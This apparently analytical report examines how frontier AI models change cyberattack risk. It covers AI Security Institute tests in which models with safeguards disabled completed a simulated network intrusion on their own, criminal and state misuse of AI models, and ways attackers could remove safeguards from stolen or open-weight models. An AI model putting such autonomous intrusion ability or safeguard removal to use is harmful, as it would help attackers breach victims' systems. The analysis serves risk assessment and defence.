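*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* notes that no earlier model had beaten Cooling Tower. GPT-6 Astra's total on Zero Energy is 11 because an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence.

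The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy's designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own, which they did without human help. However, the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

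GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run, and its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a sixth of an OC1 hobbyist's maximum budget for an operation. An OC2 budget would pay for about 60 such runs and an OC3 budget for about 6,000. The same $168 would pay for about 80 minutes of one hacker's time at the NSA salary and overheads that Halstead and Righetti use.

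An attack on a real company would cost more, because defenders would stop many attempts. If they cut the success rate to 1%, an attacker would need about 100 attempts per success, costing $16,800 in total. That is slightly more than an OC2 budget but less than 2% of an OC3 budget. A criminal who doesn't care which company they breach could accept those odds, although each failure would give the police another chance to find them.

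Zero Energy represents one company, so the result is most relevant to attacks like the one on Change Healthcare, which criminals could already carry out. More criminals may now be able to carry out such attacks, including against better-defended victims. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. The result is weaker evidence about worms, which have to work on very large numbers of computers that their creators have never seen.

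The models still fail at many harder tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, which ran the tests with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 (38%) of 226 challenges built on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, solved 34 (15%).

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber risk, one step below "Critical". A model is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The AI Security Institute thinks its results support a Critical rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy fits the second condition better, but the first is closer to what a worm's author needs.

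### What attackers have done with AI

Attackers have mostly had to work with weaker models than these. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for how dangerous the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

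Most of these users wanted help preparing for attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The users in this smaller group had higher risk scores on average. During the second half of the year, more users with little or moderate skill asked for help with live operations.

A user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. We would expect a weak correlation if AI let unskilled people do dangerous work. But the most skilled attackers may also be the best at avoiding a ban. If so, the sample leaves out many of them and the correlation is misleadingly low.

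The highest score, 100, went to a suspected state-sponsored group that broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. According to Cyberwarzone's *GTG-1002*, the group targeted about 30 organisations in mid-September 2025, and people approved the break-ins. The group used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to how much of the attack the model carried out by itself. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 report that every class of attacker it investigated has since adopted this way of working.

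Google's threat report of the same month includes a similar case, described in SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). An attacker, probably after money, broke into one organisation's cloud systems and then used AI agents to collect thousands of login details in under six hours.

Neither company uses GovAI's classes, so the classes in this table are rough inferences from their descriptions.

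| Attacker | Probable class | What the attacker did with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | TA2 | Broke into at least four websites and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform |
| Google's unnamed attacker | TA2 or TA3 | Collected thousands of login details in under six hours |
| Affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | TA2 or TA3 | Took data on about 200 companies from one software supplier, among other thefts |
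| Chinese-speaking team with two undergraduates | TA3 | Targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| Suspected state-sponsored group, 2025 | TA4 or TA5 | Targeted about 30 organisations |
| Russian state espionage group | TA5 | Targeted more than 20 organisations, and took over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |

Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. Its cases show small teams attacking many victims at once, which Anthropic judges would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. But the company chose its most notable cases, and criminals had already hit many firms at once in the 2023 MOVEit attack, before such models existed.

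The students' zero-days are the most striking result, because the NSA needed nearly a year to develop EternalBlue. But they affected network equipment, and Anthropic doesn't report that any of them would work on 10 million systems. A criminal group has also used a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop. Larsen's *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* calls it the first such case his team at Google has identified. The case came to light in the same quarter that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of AI as reaching an industrial scale.

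None of the attacks in the table is known to have caused anywhere near a billion dollars of damage. Most were data thefts, and the criminals hoped to gain modest sums. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report wanted $1.5 million to $2.5 million for a victim's data, and at least 400 such payments would be needed to reach a billion. Anthropic found no use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in these cyberattacks, so the record shows what attackers could do with the previous generation of models.

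States are gaining from AI too. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* lists Chinese, Iranian and North Korean groups that use AI for tasks such as researching targets and supporting cryptocurrency theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a Chinese group that tried to build a system to probe networks for weaknesses by itself. The gap between criminals and states may therefore stay wide even as criminals become more dangerous. But criminals wouldn't need to close that gap to carry out a billion-dollar attack, as long as they could do enough damage.

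### If a quarter of lone professionals could write elite exploits

GovAI asked survey respondents how much the risk would rise if AI removed the main obstacle to creating a worm. In the hypothetical test result, called "Elite Exploit Uplift," a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables 25% of TA2 actors to find flaws and write elite exploits in three months of full-time work. Respondents assumed that anyone could download the models and run them without safeguards.

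| Forecast for 2026 | Experts, baseline | Experts, with uplift | Forecasters, baseline | Forecasters, with uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The median expert expects the chance of such a worm to rise by a factor of about 3.5, and the median forecaster by a factor of 3. Respondents argued that lone professionals are numerous and less restrained than the top states, and that unskilled attackers are more likely to cause enormous damage by accident. Some also expected the same models to strengthen criminal groups and states. Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline damage figures implausibly high, so the size of the increase is more informative than the totals.

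Their own estimates allow a more detailed calculation for TA2. The yearly chance of an attack is the product of the other three figures.

| What AI does for TA2 | Exploit | Other tasks | Willingness | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Helps with exploits only | 25% | 8% | 85% | 1.7% |
| Helps with exploits and removes the other obstacles | 25% | 100% | 85% | 21% |

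If the other classes stay as they were, the chance of an attack by anyone rises from 4% a year to 6% in the second case and 25% in the third. The third case seems more realistic. Halstead and Righetti expect a model that can write elite exploits to be good at the remaining tasks too, because both probably depend on general coding ability. The Zero Energy results also support this, since the models completed whole attacks.

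The estimate for the second case is probably too low, even if the other tasks stay hard. It treats 25% as the chance that the whole class can develop an exploit, but in the hypothetical, a quarter of the class's members definitely can. If there are 50,000 lone professionals, 12,500 of them could write the exploit, and if 8% of those could also do the other tasks, 1,000 people could build the worm.

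After such an uplift, the risk that one of them would release it would depend largely on how many lone professionals are willing. If willingness is unrelated to skill, the chance that at least one of the 50,000 is both willing and able is about 4% if two are willing and almost 100% if 500 are. The survey's estimates of willingness are compatible with both two and 500.

### Starting from test scores

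In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, published a model that starts with scores on existing tests and estimates how much each level of performance would help an attacker. GovAI instead assumes a test result and asks how much it would matter.

The model covers nine scenarios, including ransomware attacks by OC3 criminals. For each scenario, the expected yearly harm is

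number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first estimate these four factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. To find the chance of success, they break the attack into steps. They then use two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench is based on flaws that earned bug bounties. Estimators give a range for how each factor would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. A simulation draws many values from those ranges to produce a distribution of total harm.

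Small gains can compound because the four factors are multiplied together. If AI raised each by 20%, expected harm would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). This fits one of the model's main results, that no single factor accounts for most of the uplift.

The AI models available at the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose significantly further for a model that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks. AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse.

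That seems to conflict with GovAI's calculation that the risk from lone professionals grows about 250 times even if AI helps only with exploits. But GovAI chose an attack that these people almost certainly couldn't carry out before, so any real ability is an enormous relative gain. Ransomware gangs already succeed often, so their success rate has less room to grow. AI could still make them much more dangerous by letting them attack larger and better-defended victims, which Murray and colleagues call target uplift.

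SaferAI's numbers are tentative, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact values to make decisions. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario. For the others, language models simulated the experts, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human ones but often lower estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers, so SaferAI's numbers may understate the uplift. The method also can't measure further progress once a model solves every benchmark task, and the Astra models may well have passed that point.

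### Forecasts that arrived early

GovAI's respondents also forecast when Elite Exploit Uplift would occur. The summary of Halstead and Righetti's report gives medians of 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the forecasters, while the body gives 2032 and 2030. The discrepancy no longer matters much, because the models themselves reached the necessary skill before any of these dates. Respondents answered in July and August 2025, and Mythos Preview appeared the following April.

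Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative. They don't think Elite Exploit Uplift has occurred, because no Mythos model without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version without safeguards would be enough to cause it. The Astra models' results on Zero Energy make that possibility even harder to rule out.

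GovAI's hypothetical is about people using a model, whereas the AI Security Institute tested models working without human help. An attacker's skill matters less when the model can work alone, so the main unmet condition is access to such a model without its safeguards.

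## What still limits small groups that have AI?

A small group that wants to mount a large attack with AI needs a capable model without safeguards and victims who haven't yet fixed the flaws the model finds. For most of 2026, the model was probably harder to find than the victims. That changed in November, when a Beijing company published the weights of a model about as good at breaking into simulated networks as one of Anthropic's restricted Mythos models.

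### Restricted models

Anthropic offers its strongest models in two versions. Mythos Preview at first went only to about 150 vetted organisations, through Project Glasswing. Fable, a version of Mythos with strong cyber safeguards, is for the general public. Halstead and Righetti report that access to Fable stopped in June 2026 after a US export-control directive, but it has since resumed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are also public, but they keep the safeguards that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off for its Zero Energy tests. Both companies require organisations to register for the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from August.

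Since October, Anthropic has given vetted security teams a choice of three levels of access, each with fewer safeguards than the last. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a 50-task test of Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for a user with no special access, 46 for a team approved for defensive work, and none for a team approved to carry out authorised attacks. That last team completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. Much therefore depends on whether Anthropic approves the right people. An attacker who keeps trying is also harder to block than a fixed set of tasks.

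Respondents to GovAI's survey generally thought that safeguards would mainly hold back TA1 and TA2 actors, because more sophisticated groups could get past them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious use, but respondents pointed out that it would struggle to tell attackers from legitimate researchers, who make similar requests.

Many respondents also worried that someone would steal the model's weights. Halstead and Righetti had told them to assume security that would probably stop a lone hacker, but a criminal group or a state can try much harder. Whoever stole the model could remove its safety measures and sell elite exploits as a service, and a lone professional would then need money rather than access or skill. If the model produced exploits cheaply, the thief could charge far less than the millions they have cost so far.

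Safeguards on closed models are a serious obstacle for hobbyists and lone professionals, but a weaker one for criminal groups. They matter least for the top states, which could almost certainly build a worm without such a model.

### Models anyone can download

An open-weight model removes most of this obstacle. Once people have copies, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove any safeguards. Attackers then only have to wait until somebody publishes a good enough model.

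AISI measured that wait in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) by comparing open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) used an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI and found a slightly longer lag. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) used three new and better-defended networks.

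| Test | Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks (July) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks (July) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index (October) | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new networks (December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months to its release, 5 to its weights |

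The last row matters most here, because Halstead and Righetti couldn't rule out that an open-weight Mythos-level model would cause Elite Exploit Uplift. An open-weight model now matches Mythos, at least on AISI's simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. An OC1 budget would pay for about two dozen such attacks.

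However, open-weight models may be further behind at writing elite exploits than at breaking into networks. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, an earlier version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was well behind the leading American models and couldn't manage the hardest levels. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have closed some of that gap.

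Another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, has already produced exploits for Firefox, a widely used browser. Firefox's developers publish fixes in its source code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Each exploit needed a click from the victim, so none would count as elite, but a lone professional with an OC2 budget could pay for ten.

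TA1 and TA2 actors can now get an unrestricted model as good as the best ones after a delay of several months. They don't yet have one as good as GPT-6 Astra. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would appear between April and July 2027, counting from 1 December, when AISI published the Astra results. It could come earlier, since Astra was released before that date.

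### Finding, fixing and installing

Even with an unrestricted model, an attacker who uses a known flaw has to write the exploit before most users have installed the patch. AI helps both sides find flaws, and it helps attackers write exploits and vendors write patches. Halstead and Righetti think it can do much less to speed up installation, which depends more on when people decide to update.

Releasing a patch can help attackers at first, because it shows them where the flaw was. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it built eight complete exploits that gave full control of the machine. To use the Windows exploits, an attacker would already need access to an ordinary user's account on the computer. Anthropic's public models could also write some exploits when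 their safeguards were off.

How long attackers have depends on how quickly people update. Halstead and Righetti cite these figures:

| Software | Share of users who had installed the patch |
|---|---|
| Various programs, 2008–14 | Half after 15 to 268 days, 90% after 129 to 799 days |
| Windows 10, figure from 2020 | 90% after a week |
| Windows, figure from 2021 | 80–90% after a month |
| Microsoft Exchange servers, 2021 | 80% after 10 days, over 92% after 23 days |

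The Exchange figures are probably better than average because attackers were already using those flaws, which gave owners a strong reason to patch quickly. The two Windows figures, both from Microsoft, are slightly inconsistent. Halstead and Righetti found no good recent data for other software. They guess that 90% of users of a widely used program install a patch within two weeks to three months.

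If a flaw affects a billion computers, 100 million are still vulnerable after 90% of owners have updated, which is ten times the minimum for an elite exploit. The number falls to that minimum, 10 million, only when 99% have updated.

Partial patching still slows a worm down. A simple worm that picks its targets at random would take about ten times as long to double if only a tenth as many machines were vulnerable. WannaCry doubled every 1.2 hours, so it needed about 12 hours to grow a thousandfold. At a tenth of that speed it would have needed five days, during which people could have disconnected and patched many machines.

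Hobbyists, lone professionals and most criminal groups have usually depended on published flaws, so fast patching is most useful against them. It does nothing against zero-days, so it will limit these attackers less if AI lets them find their own.

### Why the risk may rise first

Halstead and Righetti infer from the installation figures that releasing a model that is better at finding and exploiting flaws would raise the risk of worms for the first two weeks to three months. After that the effect is ambiguous. Vendors can use the same model to remove flaws before they sell a product, and Apple and Google release a new operating system about once a year. Defenders might therefore start to benefit after six to twelve months, as newer software replaces old. But this depends on how many flaws AI keeps finding in software already in use, and on how much new software people write.

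The argument works best for a single release. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June. If each new model brings up to three months of extra risk, and a better model arrives every two or three months, there may be no break between these periods. The long-term benefit could still be real, but newer models would be creating new short-term risks by the time it arrived.

Using mathematical models, Lohn and Jackson (2022) found in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* that automating exploit development helps attackers more than automating patch development helps defenders, but that getting patches installed faster could matter more than either. For example, suppose a vendor takes 10 days to write a patch and a typical user takes another 40 to install it. Halving the user's time would shorten the exposure by 20 days, compared with 5 days for halving the vendor's time.

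Much also depends on how many flaws a program has. Suppose defenders find and fix 90% of the serious ones. A program that began with 20 would have two left, which attackers may never find, but one that began with 2,000 would have 200 left, and a worm may need only one. Defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might when they use similar models. Halstead and Righetti think this overlap could be large or small, because people will use different models and instruct them differently.

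Lohn has since looked at AI's wider effects. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, summarises his findings that AI will probably give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones, but may also help them design software with fewer weaknesses. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn doubts that it is very useful to ask which side has the advantage overall, since the aim should be to help defenders either way.

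The effect of an AI model on cyberattacks depends on which attackers it helps. Halstead and Righetti give the example of a model that helps only the top states to find elite exploits. It might make worms cheaper to build relative to the cost of defence and still reduce the number of attacks, because those states rarely want to release a worm and vendors would use the same model to fix flaws. The same model would be much more dangerous if 50,000 lone professionals had it.

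### What Project Glasswing has found

Project Glasswing is the best evidence so far of what defenders can do with a head start. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic says the project found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious or critical. The figures come partly from a survey of only some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

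Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them, at least in public. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, reviewed the 37,966 findings Anthropic had reported by November. Of these, 7,349 were public and only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

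These figures don't contradict Anthropic's larger total, because the two counts cover different things. The partners may have fixed many flaws in their own products without telling anyone, and maintainers may have fixed others without anybody updating the record. Even so, 217 fixes out of nearly 38,000 findings is only 0.6%, so the true rate is low unless the count missed a very large number of fixes. Many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers, who have to check every report before they can act on it.

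Mozilla, which has paid engineers, did much better. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, after gaining access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous fourteen months, so its monthly rate rose about fourteenfold. The head start seems to help organizations most when they have the staff to use it.

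Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Garrity credits to Anthropic. This could mean that most of the flaws aren't very useful to attackers, or that defenders fixed the dangerous ones in time. Patches written by AI can also introduce new security problems, according to The Hacker News.

Users have more fixes to install. Microsoft fixed a record 1,329 flaws in December, two of which attackers were already exploiting (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,329 Security Flaws as Hackers Actively Exploit Two*, 2026). Most people receive fixes in a few large updates, so the work of installing them doesn't grow in proportion to the number of flaws. But each fix gives attackers another flaw to study and use against anyone who hasn't updated.

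### Three ways to release a model

Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents to compare three policies for a model that had reached Elite Exploit Uplift.

| Policy | Who can use the model's full abilities | Respondents' main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights without refusals | Anyone, immediately | None listed, since this was the baseline |
| Closed model with safeguards | Nobody outside the company, if the safeguards hold | Stronger attackers could get past the safeguards or steal the model |
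| Head start for defenders | Four software companies and three bug bounty organisations for four months, then anyone | Four months may be too short, and the final release would undo much of the benefit |

The median expert and the median forecaster both thought the second and third policies would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with the first. Experts and forecasters disagreed a lot about the size of the reduction, and some expected it to be small. Halstead and Righetti conclude that there was no clear consensus on which policy was best.

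A real argument for open release is that it gives every defender the model, including small firms and volunteers who would never be among seven chosen organisations. It also avoids the safeguards that make defensive work harder on a closed model. But the argument requires defenders to install patches for the flaws the model finds before attackers exploit them, and the record of the open-source projects in Glasswing isn't encouraging on this.

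The head start has since had a rough test in practice. About 150 organisations had access to Mythos Preview from April, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November. Defenders therefore had about seven months instead of four, and many more of them took part than in the survey's scenario. The weights have been available for only a few weeks, so it is too soon to judge the result by the attacks that followed. But many findings are not marked as fixed, which suggests that the respondents who thought four months too short were right.

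Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, tried a much shorter version in August. It delayed publishing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is the bottom of Halstead and Righetti's range for installing patches alone, so it leaves no time to find the flaws or write the fixes.

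Both companies' choices also show a limit of the survey's question, which treated the policy as applying to all frontier models. In practice, each developer sets its own policy. If one company keeps its model closed and another publishes a similar one five months later, lone attackers get the second model, and the first company has in effect given defenders a five-month head start.

### Official warnings and a practitioner's reply

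On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI would pose a greater cyber risk than they had expected. They said that assumptions about risk could go out of date "in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). In August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined dozens of others in an open letter about a "limited window" to strengthen defences (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*).

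Several of the signatories sell both AI models and security products, so they have an interest in persuading companies to spend more on defence. But the time limit they describe is consistent with measurements by AISI, a government body that sells neither.

Some security professionals think the focus on new exploits is misplaced. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic criminals don't need zero-days because they can still break into plenty of companies through years-old flaws. By mid-September, he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days and little evidence that attackers were routinely using AI to create them. The attack on Change Healthcare fits his view, since the criminals got in with stolen login details.

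If he is right, criminal groups hold back from advanced exploits partly because they don't need them. A company worried about an ordinary break-in would then do better to patch old flaws and add a second login check than to prepare for a worm. This is good advice for most companies, but it is less useful for judging the risk from the few people who want to cause widespread destruction, because they may not be able to reach enough computers through old flaws.

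Sanabria's post also came before October, when a wave of critical flaws became public. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says AI's cyber risks began to materialise that month, although he takes the strain on security teams as a sign that they were doing their job. More disclosed flaws don't necessarily mean more attacks, so Sanabria could still be right about what criminals use. He expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it becomes good enough to carry out an entire attack. AISI's results suggest that openly available models are already close to that, at least against networks that no security team is monitoring.
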